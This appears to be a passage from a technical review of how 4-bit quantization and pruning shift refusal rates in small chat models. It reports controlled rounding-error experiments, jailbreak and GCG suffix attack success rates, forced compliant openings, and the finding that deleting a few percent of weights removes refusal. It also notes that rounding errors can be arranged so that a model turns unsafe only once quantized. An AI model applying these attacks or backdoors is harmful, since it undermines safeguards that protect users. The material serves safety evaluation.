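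At 4 bits, churn in Kaya's models roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0% of prompts, but random sampling alone causes about as much churn. When Kaya sampled tokens at random, the 4-bit build and the original disagreed on 18.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 19.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. Two sampled runs of the original disagreed nearly as often, and the difference was not significant for either model. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) describes the same pattern for social bias, where up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score. Kaya therefore based the tests on the net shift and reported churn only as context.

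### Two shifts in opposite directions

In the first test, each model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. The 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of the requests, compared with 18.0% for the original, an increase of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). The judge's label changed to harmful on 68 prompts and away from harmful on 33. In Llama-3.2-3B, 104 labels changed, half in each direction, so the overall rate stayed the same. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift.

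Qwen2.5-3B's shift is +19.4 points by human labels, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is so wide because Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge had given the original and the 4-bit build different labels, but only a sample of 50 pairs on which its labels matched. In the first group, only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 pairs and only the original's in 9, which contributes 4.4 points to the estimate. The other 15 points come from the 50 sampled pairs. Kaya drew 25 of these from the 393 prompts for which the judge had found neither reply harmful, so each stands for almost 16 prompts and can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The direction of the shift is much better supported than its size. Labels from Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, also show an increase, of 11.0 points.

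Qwen2.5-3B's shift also appeared with two forced tokens (+6.8 points) and was smaller with none (from 1.6% to 4.3%). With the generic opening "Sure, here is", the shift was +4.3 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

In the second test, the models wrote the openings of their responses themselves. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests that use real-world jailbreak tactics. On 200 of them, Kaya noticed that the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied much less often than the original, and then tested this on 400 others. The original fulfilled 45.0% of the new prompts and the 4-bit build 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). The 8-bit build did not differ significantly from the original. The second set of prompts was needed because an apparent 10-point rise in Qwen3-4B's compliance on the first set shrank to 3.8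 points on the second and was no longer significant after correction. This test had no human labels, but Llama-3.2-3B's compliance also dropped by 7.2 points when scored by Llama Guard, and by 5.0 points when the judge scored it on SORRY-Bench, a different set of harmful requests.

The next table gives the percentage-point change from each original to its 4-bit build. A dagger marks the two shifts that were significant in the main tests.

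| Model | Harmful replies after a forced opening | Jailbreak prompts fulfilled | Refusal of safe XSTest prompts | Refusal of harmless prompts in jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2† | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3† | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | +1.2 | −8.6 |

The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B refused 15.2% of 210 harmless requests written like jailbreaks, compared with 9.5% for the original (last column). This shows that it had not become better at recognizing harm, and it seems to have reacted partly to the style of the prompt. Kaya did not plan this comparison in advance or correct it for multiple tests, so it is weaker evidence than the drop in compliance.

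The two tests differ in their prompts and in whether the model generates the opening of its reply. To separate these factors, Kaya reran the jailbreak prompts, forcing each reply to begin with "Sure, here is". Llama-3.2-3B's shift disappeared (−1.3 points, not significant), so on these prompts the shift depends on the model generating its own opening. Qwen2.5-3B did not shift here either. Its shift may require a more strongly compliant opening or depend on the particular requests.

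A general loss of ability does not explain the results. Kaya measured ability by the probability that each build assigns to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. Quantization lowered this probability, raising perplexity by about 15% for Qwen2.5-3B and only 4% for Llama-3.2-3B, yet Llama-3.2-3B had the larger shift by the judge's labels. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30% without changing its rate of harmful replies after a forced opening. However, in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, this build failed to stop and wrote the user's next message. Kaya ran no task benchmark, so a test of reasoning or knowledge might still have shown a connection.

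### How rounding changes a refusal margin

A numerical example helps explain why some errors cause only churn and others a net shift. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses whenever the highest-scoring first token that would begin a refusal scores above the highest-scoring one that would begin a compliant answer. The prompt's *margin* is the first score minus the second, so the model refuses when the margin is above zero. The margins below are invented.

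| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +3.0 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −2.5 | 50% |
| Error with mixed effects | +3.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −1.3 | −2.1 | 50% |
| Error with a consistent effect | +2.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.3 | −3.0 | 25% |

In the second row, the error raises some margins and lowers others, by about 0.5 on average. Prompt 3 flips to compliance and prompt 5 flips to refusal, so the refusal rate stays the same. In the third row, the error lowers every margin by 0.5. Two prompts flip again, but both flip to compliance, so the refusal rate falls by 25 percentage points. If the error raised every margin by 0.5, prompts 5 and 6 would flip to refusal and the rate would rise to 75%.

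In symbols, if *mᵢ* is the original's margin on prompt *i*, the build's margin is

*m̃ᵢ* = *mᵢ* + *μ* + *εᵢ*,

where *μ* is the error's average effect over all prompts and *εᵢ* is the part that varies between prompts. The varying part causes churn, and a non-zero *μ* usually causes a net shift. If *μ* is zero and the *εᵢ* follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the chance that a prompt flips is Φ(−|*mᵢ*|/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to 16% for a margin of one *σ* and 2% for a margin of two. Even then, the rate can move if more prompts lie just above zero than just below. A model that refuses almost everything by a small margin can only lose refusals, whatever the error, and this is one way in which a model could lean.

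*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested the normal-noise formula on reward models, which score replies for use in training. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, 88.9% to 100% of the flipped decisions had an original margin below 2*σ*. The formula worked less well for language models acting as judges. It predicted that 4-bit rounding would flip 23.6% of a Qwen2.5-3B judge's decisions, but the actual figure was 37.6% because decisions with margins of three to five *σ* also flipped.

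Razan and Shivam (2026) found a similar result for refusals in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization*. According to Kaya's summary, they compared real 4-bit rounding with random noise in the weights and measured the margin at the first token. The refusals with the smallest margins in the original model were the ones that broke, as the margin picture implies, but the noise model predicted too few flips. Real rounding must therefore affect margins differently from random noise. Wu and colleagues, in a 2026 study of sixteen models, propose that rounding shrinks them. First-token margins also don't capture the rest of a reply, whereas Kaya judged whole replies.

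Random noise in the weights does not guarantee mixed effects on the prompts. The same random numbers act on every prompt, so a noisy model's *μ* can by chance lie well above or below zero. The chance part averages out only over many draws. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) illustrates this with a 0.6-billion-weight model on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 35.1% after 4-bit rounding, and 38.6% and 33.4% after two draws of noise of the same power. Rounding would have looked worse than noise if only the first draw had been tested, and better if only the second had.

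### Replacing the rounding error

Kaya's controls start from the rounding error itself. For each weight matrix *W* that the 4-bit build quantizes, the error is

*E* = *Ŵ* − *W*,

where *Ŵ* is the rounded matrix. If rounding takes a weight from 0.12 to 0.10, its entry in *E* is −0.02. Adding *E* back to the original gives a 16-bit model with the same weights as the 4-bit build, and replacing *E* with something else gives a control.

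For the *shuffled* controls, Kaya rearranged the errors at random within each group of 64 weights, so that each group kept the same set of errors but they no longer belonged to the weights that produced them. For example, the weight 0.12 might receive its neighbour's error of +0.01 and become 0.13. The *Gaussian* controls replace the errors with normally distributed noise, scaled so that each row of the matrix changes by the same total amount as under rounding. There are three shuffled and three Gaussian controls for each of the two shifts.

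The *mirror*, *W* − *E*, changes every weight by exactly as much as rounding does but in the opposite direction, so 0.12 becomes 0.14. It should shift the model in the same direction as the real build if the model responds the same way to any disturbance, and in the opposite direction if the response depends on the error. Kaya also built *W* + *aE* with *a* = ½ and *a* = 2, which turn 0.12 into 0.11 and 0.08, to see how the shift grows with the size of the error.

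Kaya checked the method by testing *W* + *E* as an ordinary 16-bit model. This model chose the same first token as the real 4-bit build on at least 99.5% of 200 prompts and reproduced both shifts, at +4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. A first attempt with 150 prompts had given +0.7 for Qwen2.5-3B, which shows that 150 prompts are too few to measure a shift of this size.

The table shows the percentage-point change from the original model in Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies and in the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled.

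| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled error (three draws) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise (three draws) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random draws | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror, *W* − *E* | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error, *W* + ½*E* | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error, *W* + 2*E* | +10.7 | −17.8 |

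Under Kaya's decision rule, the direction of a shift counts as the model's lean if the six random controls on average shift the same way as the real build, with an interval that excludes zero, and the mirror does not reverse it. The direction counts as specific to the rounding error if the mirror clearly shifts the other way, or if the random average is indistinguishable from zero and the real build clearly differs from that average. Both shifts met this last condition. The real build exceeded the random average by 5.8 points in Qwen2.5-3B (95% interval 3.0 to 8.7) and fell below it by 9.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B (5.9 to 12.3). Neither mirror by itself differed significantly from the original, although both estimates had the expected sign.

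These intervals account for which prompts were chosen but not for which six random errors were drawn. The six results for Llama-3.2-3B have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which puts the real build less than two standard deviations from their average. A random error of the same size might therefore sometimes shift this model as far as rounding did. The shuffled controls alone averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. Part of Llama-3.2-3B's shift may also occur whichever sign the error has, because the average of the real and mirrored shifts is (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3 points. The evidence is clearer for Qwen2.5-3B, whose random results have a standard deviation of about 2 points. For both models, the experiment gives stronger evidence that the direction of the shift depends on the specific error added to the weights than that rounding errors have unusually large effects.

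### The size of the error

The shifts grew almost in proportion to the error. From the mirrored error (*a* = −1) to twice the real error (*a* = 2), the fitted slope was +4.6 points per unit of *a* for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B, with both intervals well away from zero. Such an orderly sequence is unlikely to arise by chance, which partly makes up for the small number of random draws. The builds with half and twice the real error are 16-bit models that no quantizer would produce, but they show that the real build lies on a trend.

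Perplexity grew more steeply with the error than the shift in behaviour did. For Llama-3.2-3B, half the error raised perplexity on the original model's own replies by about 0.5%, the full error by 4% and twice the error by 25%. Halving the error removed nearly nine tenths of the perplexity increase but less than half of the shift in behaviour. This is probably because the original model generated these replies, so almost any change to the weights makes them less likely. The mirror also raised perplexity, by about 6%. A loss that increases whichever way the error points grows roughly with the square of a small error, while a shift that reverses with the error grows in proportion to it. A small rounding error can therefore change how often a model refuses before it visibly affects perplexity.

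### The same bit width with other quantizers

Kaya then tested other quantizers on the two models that had shifted. The Q4_K_M versions ran in llama.cpp, so Kaya compared them with originals running in the same program. A dash means Kaya gives no figure.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlx-lm default, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
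| mlx-lm, groups of 32 | 5.00 | +4.1 | – |
| mlx-lm, mixed 4 and 6 bits | 4.77 | +8.0 | – |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B. Q4_K_M reproduced neither, although it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels. Its larger file does not explain this for Qwen2.5-3B, because the mlx-lm build with groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight and still shifted. The stable rates fit the earlier audit, in which no Q4_K_M build's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points. However, Kaya's two builds were made without an importance matrix, and many of the files people download are made with one.

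The similarity of two rounding errors did not predict whether they would have the same effect. Cosine similarity is 1 for errors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ's error had a cosine of 0.32 with the default error and produced about half the shift. MXFP4's error was almost unrelated, at 0.07, and produced a larger shift in the same direction. AWQ's error in Qwen2.5-3B had a cosine of only 0.04, though AWQ also rescales the weights, which makes the comparison less direct. An error's size doesn't reliably predict its effect either. *QAM-W* (2026), which proposes a new quantization method, found that GPTQ's errors in Mistral-7B changed the layers' outputs only about 57% as much as their size in the weights would suggest, because GPTQ steers its errors away from the inputs that matter most.

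Because the pattern of rounding errors affects a model's behavior so much, an attacker can deliberately arrange those errors so that the model behaves well at 16 bits and badly once quantized. Passing safety tests at 16 bits therefore doesn't show that a quantized version is safe.

### Movement along the refusal direction

Rounding error may push a prompt's activation along the refusal direction, even though the direction itself survives quantization well. Kaya reports that Chhabra and Khalili found that the directions in 8-bit and AWQ builds had a cosine above 0.99 with the original's. To check for movement along the direction, Kaya recorded the activation's projection at the point where the model begins to write and compared each build with its original.

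For the real errors, the projections moved as expected. After a forced opening, the projection of Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build was 0.80 lower than the original's, and this decrease grew with the dose. The mirror's projection was slightly higher than the original's (+0.13). Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build, which complied less, had a slightly higher projection than its original on the jailbreak prompts (+0.13), and its mirror had a slightly lower one (−0.13).

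Other builds moved the projection just as far with no change in behaviour. In Qwen2.5-3B, one Gaussian control lowered the projection by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, but neither made the model significantly more compliant. The default 4-bit build lowered it even further on the jailbreak prompts (−1.42), where the model's behaviour did not change at all. In Llama-3.2-3B, doubling the error produced the largest drop in compliance but moved the projection towards compliance (−0.33). Across 14 or 15 builds of each model, the rank correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B (not significant) and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B (barely significant). A developer could not use these correlations to decide whether a build is safe.

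Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found a similar gap with a different internal measure. They estimated which words each of six models was closest to expressing just before the first token of its reply, then counted how many concern risk or refusal. Their score is the probability that a dangerous prompt produces more such words than a harmless one. For Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 0.895 to about 0.854 under NF4, so the model separated the two kinds of prompt less well. Its replies did not get worse, however. Harmful replies fell from 20.4% to 18.8%, and refusals of dangerous prompts rose from 38.3% to 40.3%. Based on words that signal compliance, they conclude that the main weakness of quantized models is greater compliance with dangerous prompts. Their behavioural test does not support this, since none of the six models gave more harmful replies at 4 bits than at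 16.

### Errors on ordinary text

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, found that different quantization methods mostly fail on the same ordinary text, even though each produces its own rounding error. They quantized four models of 7 to 70 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits with several methods, including AWQ, GPTQ and NormalFloat (the family that contains NF4). For each of 10,000 English web documents, they measured how much quantization lowered the probability the model gave the text. Across 50 pairs of methods, these drops had an average correlation of 0.82, though the average was only 0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B. For two methods applied to the same model, the worst-affected tenths of the documents had an average Jaccard similarity (shared documents divided by all documents in either set) of 0.51, compared with about 0.05 by chance.

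The original model largely determines which documents quantization harms most. Chang and colleagues found that these documents produce unusually small activations in the original model's upper layers. The model normalizes activations before each block of computation, which in these layers tends to make the small ones larger than the others. These larger inputs amplify the errors in the quantized weights, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. Restoring only the upper layers to 16 bits helps little. In the 12-billion-weight Mistral model at 3 bits, it lowered perplexity on the worst-affected documents from 8.67 to 8.05, compared with 5.60 for the original model.

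This result is compatible with Kaya's because the two studies measure different things. Chang and colleagues measure how much rounding lowers a text's probability, and different errors can lower it by similar amounts. In Kaya's mirror test on Qwen2.5-3B, *E* and −*E* raised perplexity by nearly equal amounts (15% and 14%), but the estimated shifts in harmful replies had opposite signs. The original model's margins may determine which prompts are easy to disturb, while the rounding error determines whether the disturbance pushes the model towards refusing or complying. Chang and colleagues did not test refusals, so it is still unknown whether different quantizers also disturb the same harmful requests.

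Kaya's results come from three models of 3 to 4 billion weights, and only two of them shifted. Larger models might refuse by wider margins and shift less. Kaya also measured the two shifts only with greedy decoding, while chat programs usually sample. With sampling, a borderline prompt gets each label some of the time instead of switching completely from one to the other. Repeating the controls with sampling and many more random draws would show whether ordinary rounding errors often cause shifts this large, or whether these two builds were unusual.

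## How pruning changes refusal

Rounding moves almost every weight a little. Pruning leaves most weights unchanged and sets the others to zero, so how far it disturbs a model depends mainly on the sparsity. Suppose the weights of a matrix follow a bell curve, and a method deletes the smallest share *p* of them, up to a cut-off of *a* standard deviations. The deleted weights then account for

*p* − 2*aφ*(*a*)

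of the matrix's squared magnitude, where *φ* is the normal density. The square root of this is the relative error, which comes to about 2% at 10% sparsity, 7% at 20% and 27% at 50%. Rounding to 4 bits in mlx-lm's default format changes a typical matrix by about 9%. Deleting a fifth of the weights is therefore a disturbance of roughly the same size as 4-bit rounding, and deleting half of them is about three times as large. Most of the evidence that pruning weakens refusal more than quantization does comes from 50% sparsity or from removing whole layers.

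### How pruning methods choose weights

Magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero, needs no calibration text. Some versions rank each matrix's weights separately. Others rank all the model's weights together, which removes the most from the matrices with the smallest weights.

Wanda, which also considers each weight's input, scores the weight that connects input *j* to output *i* as

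*Sᵢⱼ* = |*Wᵢⱼ*| × ‖*Xⱼ*‖,

where ‖*Xⱼ*‖ is the norm of the input over the calibration text, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values at every token. A weight of 0.5 whose input has norm 1 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.1 whose input has norm 10 scores 1.0. Magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 first, while Wanda would delete the 0.5.

The score is the amount by which the output would change over the calibration text if the method deleted that weight alone. When it deletes many weights at once, their effects can add up or cancel, which the score ignores. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, accordingly describe Wanda as an approximate way to keep

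‖*WX* − (*M* ⊙ *W*)*X*‖²

small, where *M* is a mask of zeros and ones that marks which weights stay. GPTQ minimizes the same kind of quantity, except that it rounds weights where Wanda deletes them. Wanda compares each weight only with the others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights.

Because the norms come from the calibration text, a weight that matters mostly for refusal can get a low score. In an invented example, two weights of 0.2 feed the same output. The "general" weight's input is about 0.1 on any text. The "harm" weight's input is about 1 while the model processes a harmful request and 0.01 otherwise. Over 10,000 tokens of harmless text, the general input has a norm of 10 and the harm input a norm of 1. The scores are 2.0 and 0.2, so Wanda deletes the harm weight. If 500 of the 10,000 tokens come from harmful requests, the harm input's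 norm rises to about 22 and the weight's score to about 4.5, so Wanda deletes the general weight instead. Magnitude pruning scores both weights the same because it ignores their inputs.

### Early results in both directions

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested three models with five compression methods on eight aspects of trustworthiness. They found that 4-bit models were about as trustworthy as the originals, and that moderate quantization even improved some aspects, such as ethics and fairness. Pruning lowered trustworthiness significantly, even at 50% sparsity, as did quantization to 3 bits. Pruning half the weights did more harm than 4-bit quantization even though it saves less memory (at most half, compared with almost three quarters). However, trustworthiness here covers much more than refusal, so these results are only weak evidence about refusal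 itself.

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) reported in *Pruning for Protection* that light pruning made models harder to jailbreak. They wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories such as misinformation and cybercrime, and put each task into ten jailbreak templates, for 2,250 prompts. The templates assign the model a role, divert it to another task, or claim special privileges for the user. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral-7B Instruct v0.2, using Wanda to prune only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 labelled the replies and agreed with the researchers' labels on all 59 validation examples.

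Llama-2's refusal rate rose with sparsity up to 20%, by an average of 8.5% across the five categories, but at 30% it fell below the unpruned model's. Vicuna's refusal rate rose moderately, and Mistral's, which was the lowest to begin with, hardly changed. Garbled replies probably don't explain the rise, because the researchers counted irrelevant and inadequate answers as successful jailbreaks. Llama-2 also kept most of its ability at 20% sparsity. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 48.3% to 47.5%, and its score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 19.7% to 18.2%. At 30% sparsity, its maths score fell to 15.5%.

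Attention holds about a third of the weights in Llama-2-7B's layers, so 20% attention sparsity removes only about 7% of the layers' weights. Pruning the non-attention weights as well, or only those, gave less resistance at the same sparsity.

Hasan and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, in which a simpler model relies less on accidental patterns. They measured the share of attention from words in the harmful task that went to other words in the task rather than to the surrounding template. In Llama-2 this share was highest at 20% sparsity, where refusal also peaked, so the template may have distracted the pruned model less. The 20% build also had higher perplexity on the jailbreak templates than the original did, though its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 6.94 to 7.16. As a further check, they used Wanda to prune 30% of the coefficients of simple linear regressions.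 This lowered the error on new data when the inputs were strongly correlated and the noise was low, in one case from 1.48 to 1.45.

The attention result is only a correlation across a few sparsity levels of one model. The study's benchmarks also don't measure over-refusal, so the pruned Llama-2 may have become more likely to refuse any prompt written like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B seems to have changed in this way.

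Two further tests by Hasan and colleagues add little evidence that pruning improves refusal. With AdvBench requests in the same templates, Llama-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts before pruning and 5,706 at 20% sparsity, leaving almost no room for improvement. They also ran GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when appended to a request. It succeeded on four of ten requests against the original model and on none at 30% sparsity. They call this difference significant (*p* = 0.03), but a two-sided exact test on the same counts gives *p* = 0.09, and the attack again succeeded on four of ten requests at 40% sparsity.

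### Deleting half the weights

Chhabra and Khalili pruned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 50% sparsity in all layers. They ran Wanda once with each of their two calibration texts, the general instructions and the refusals. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 100 AdvBench requests, with success judged by keyword search. The plain requests had no markers around the user's turn, which probably explains the original Llama-2's 16% rate. The suffix attack adds precomputed strings to the request. The sampling attack changes how the model picks its tokens, and the results shown for it are with the markers in place.

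| Build | Plain requests | Suffix attack | Sampling attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 16 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Llama-2, Wanda on refusals | 17 | 13 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2, Wanda on general text | 17 | 24 | 2.2 |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 60 | 35 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3, original | 1 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3, Wanda on refusals | 1 | 4 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3, Wanda on general text | 4 | 13 | 11.2 |

Even at this sparsity, Wanda barely changed how the models answered plain requests, but it made them more vulnerable to attacks, and more so when the calibration text contained no refusals. In both models, the suffix attack succeeded about 10 percentage points more often after calibration on general text than after calibration on refusals. This is consistent with the worked example. However, the calibration refusals came from the same collection as the test requests, so the protection may be smaller for other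 kinds of harmful requests.

Calibrating on refusals instead of general text lowered average accuracy on five standard tests of reasoning and reading. The average fell from 61.2% to 59.5% for Llama-2 and from 61.7% to 61.4% for Llama-3.

Magnitude pruning did by far the most damage to refusal of plain requests, but it also made the models worse in general. Llama-2's average accuracy was only 53.6%, and Chhabra and Khalili left out Llama-3 because it lost too much performance. Some of the 60% attack success rate may therefore come from nonsense responses, which a keyword search counts as successful attacks.

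### Whether the refusal direction explains the loss

Chhabra and Khalili looked for the cause in the refusal direction. In every compressed build they still found a single direction that controlled refusal, but in most pruned builds the best direction came from a different layer or token than in the original. For Llama-2 with magnitude pruning, it moved from layer 14 to layer 12, and from the last token of the prompt to the fifth from last. In the quantized builds, the layer and token did not change. They conclude that pruned models are less safe than quantized ones because pruning alters this direction, and they base their repair method on this explanation.

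The pruned builds do not support it well. For each build, the next table shows the cosine similarity between its direction and the original's, alongside the success of attacks.

| Build | Similarity to the original direction | Plain requests (%) | Suffix attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Wanda on general text | 0.54 | 17 | 24 |
| Llama-2, Wanda on refusals | 0.35 | 17 | 13 |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 0.34 | 60 | 35 |
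| Llama-3, Wanda on general text | 0.90 | 4 | 13 |
| Llama-3, Wanda on refusals | 0.73 | 1 | 4 |

Builds with a larger change in the refusal direction were not consistently less safe, which is evidence against the change causing the loss of safety. Among the Llama-2 builds, magnitude pruning and Wanda calibrated on refusals changed the direction almost equally, but plain requests succeeded 60% of the time with one and 17% with the other. Within each model, the Wanda build that stayed closer to the original direction resisted the suffix attack less well. The Llama-3 build calibrated on general text lost more safety than the other Llama-3 build, although its direction did not change position.

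The similarity figures are also hard to interpret when the directions come from different layers or tokens. A model represents a prompt differently at each layer and token, so the directions at layers 12 and 14 would probably differ in the original model too. If several candidate directions work about equally well, a small disturbance could also change which one the procedure picks without affecting refusal much. Chhabra and Khalili give no attack success rates for their quantized builds, so the claim that an intact direction kept those models safe depends on other studies. Kaya's results for 4-bit builds are another reason for caution, because movement along the direction did not reliably predict compliance.

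The evidence fits the view that deleting half of a model's weights changes its activations far more than 8-bit rounding does, and that this larger change affects both the refusal direction and refusal behavior. The change in the refusal direction does not necessarily cause the change in behavior.

### Lost and gained refusals at low sparsity

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* compares pruning and quantization at more similar sizes of error. It tests six chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights, each in four compressed builds: 8-bit, NF4, and magnitude-pruned to 10% and 20% sparsity with all the weights ranked together. Each build answered the same 100 harmful prompts with greedy decoding and a limit of 64 tokens. The study reports two rates for each build: the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction, and the share that the original model refused but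 the build did not.

The gap between the two rates gives the number of gained refusals if both are shares of all 100 prompts. The study's definition would also allow the lost refusals to be a share of only the prompts the original model refused, but the reported rates rule this out. Each original model must have refused fewer than 100 prompts, because a model that refused all 100 could not have gained any refusals. All 24 rates are exact whole percentages, and for every model at least one of them is 1%, 7% or 9%, which no count out of fewer than 100 prompts can give exactly.

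Quantizing Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits changed 21 labels. The model lost 5 refusals and gained 16, so its refusal rate rose by 11 percentage points. Pruning Llama-3.2-1B to 20% sparsity instead changed 24 labels. It lost 14 refusals and gained 10, so the rate fell by 4 points. The table gives lost and gained refusals for all the builds.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 10% sparsity | 20% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
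| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 / 10 | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 8 / 4 | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 / 2 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |
| All six | 19 / 24 | 34 / 46 | 28 / 35 | 44 / 40 |

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* concludes that compression systematically degrades guardrails and that pruning causes the collapse of the part of the model responsible for safety. In its own figures, however, the 24 builds together lost 125 refusals and gained 145. The refusal rate rose in 12 builds, stayed level in 6 and fell in 6. The largest fall (7 lost and 2 gained, in Qwen2.5-7B at 20% sparsity) has a *p*-value of 0.18 in McNemar's test. The only two changes with *p*-values below 0.05 are increases, in the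 8-bit and 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B. With 24 comparisons, about one such result would be unsurprising even if compression had no effect on refusal rates.

Pruning to 20% is the only treatment that removed more refusals than it added overall (44 against 40), a difference far too small to be evidence of harm. It changed 14% of labels, about as many as 4-bit rounding (13%), as expected from the similar size of the two errors. The study also argues that larger models are more stable. This holds for the two Llama models, but Gemma-2-2B changed fewer labels at 4 bits than Mistral-7B.

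The refusal labels are also uncertain. The detector counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of nine terms, including "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful", so it also counts replies that give a warning and then comply. It may also miss refusals written with a curly apostrophe, as a detector tested by Abbas and colleagues did. The phrase list in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) at first had this gap too, and Llama-3.2 uses that apostrophe. If the nine terms have the same gap, a build of Llama-3.2-1B that only switched from "can't" to "cannot" would appear to have gained a refusal.

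### Removing whole layers

Depth pruning removes whole layers instead of zeroing scattered weights, so it makes a model smaller and faster in any format. Dhoka and colleagues applied it to four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, removing the layers that changed their input least. Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B each lost 2 of 16 layers, SmolLM2-1.7B lost 4 of 24, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 7 of 28.

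Pruning reduced refusal in all four models. The original models refused 66% to 97% of 100 unsafe XSTest prompts, and the pruned models refused 29% to 51%. The phrase detector, with the apostrophes fixed, matched human labels on 92% of 240 replies, so detector error alone cannot have produced a drop this large. The calibration text does not explain the drop either, because a sixth of the examples came from a set that included harmful requests.

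The pruned models seem to refuse both harmless and unsafe prompts less often. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 51% of the harmless prompts. After pruning, its average score over both kinds of prompt fell only from 0.73 to about 0.58. Given the range for unsafe prompts, this implies that the pruned model refused between 12% and 34% of the harmless ones. A developer who looked only at the average would miss most of the change.

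These models refused less often, but they may not have become much more useful to someone seeking harm. All four kept at most 5% of their original score at calling software functions and at most 7% at maths, and Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the replies to unsafe prompts contained anything harmful. They also fine-tuned the pruned models, which restored much of what the models had lost, so the figures from before fine-tuning describe models that a careful developer would not release.

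### Where refusal sits in the weights

Pruning would threaten refusal most if refusal depended on a few weights that looked unimportant on ordinary text. Wei and colleagues found some evidence for this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. They identified about 3% of the weights as important for refusing harmful requests but not for general ability. When they analyzed *ranks*, the simple patterns that add up to a weight matrix, the figure was about 2.5%. Removing either set raised attack success from zero to over 90%, while the models kept most of their accuracy on six standard tests.

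Ordinary pruning does not target these weights, but it may remove some of them when it is calibrated only on general text, because they are defined partly by how little they matter for such text. This may explain why Wanda preserved refusal better when Chhabra and Khalili included refusals in its calibration data. Wei and colleagues also found that removing the weights that mattered least for safety slightly improved resistance to jailbreaks. Hasan and colleagues may have seen the same effect, if light pruning of the attention layers mostly removes such weights.

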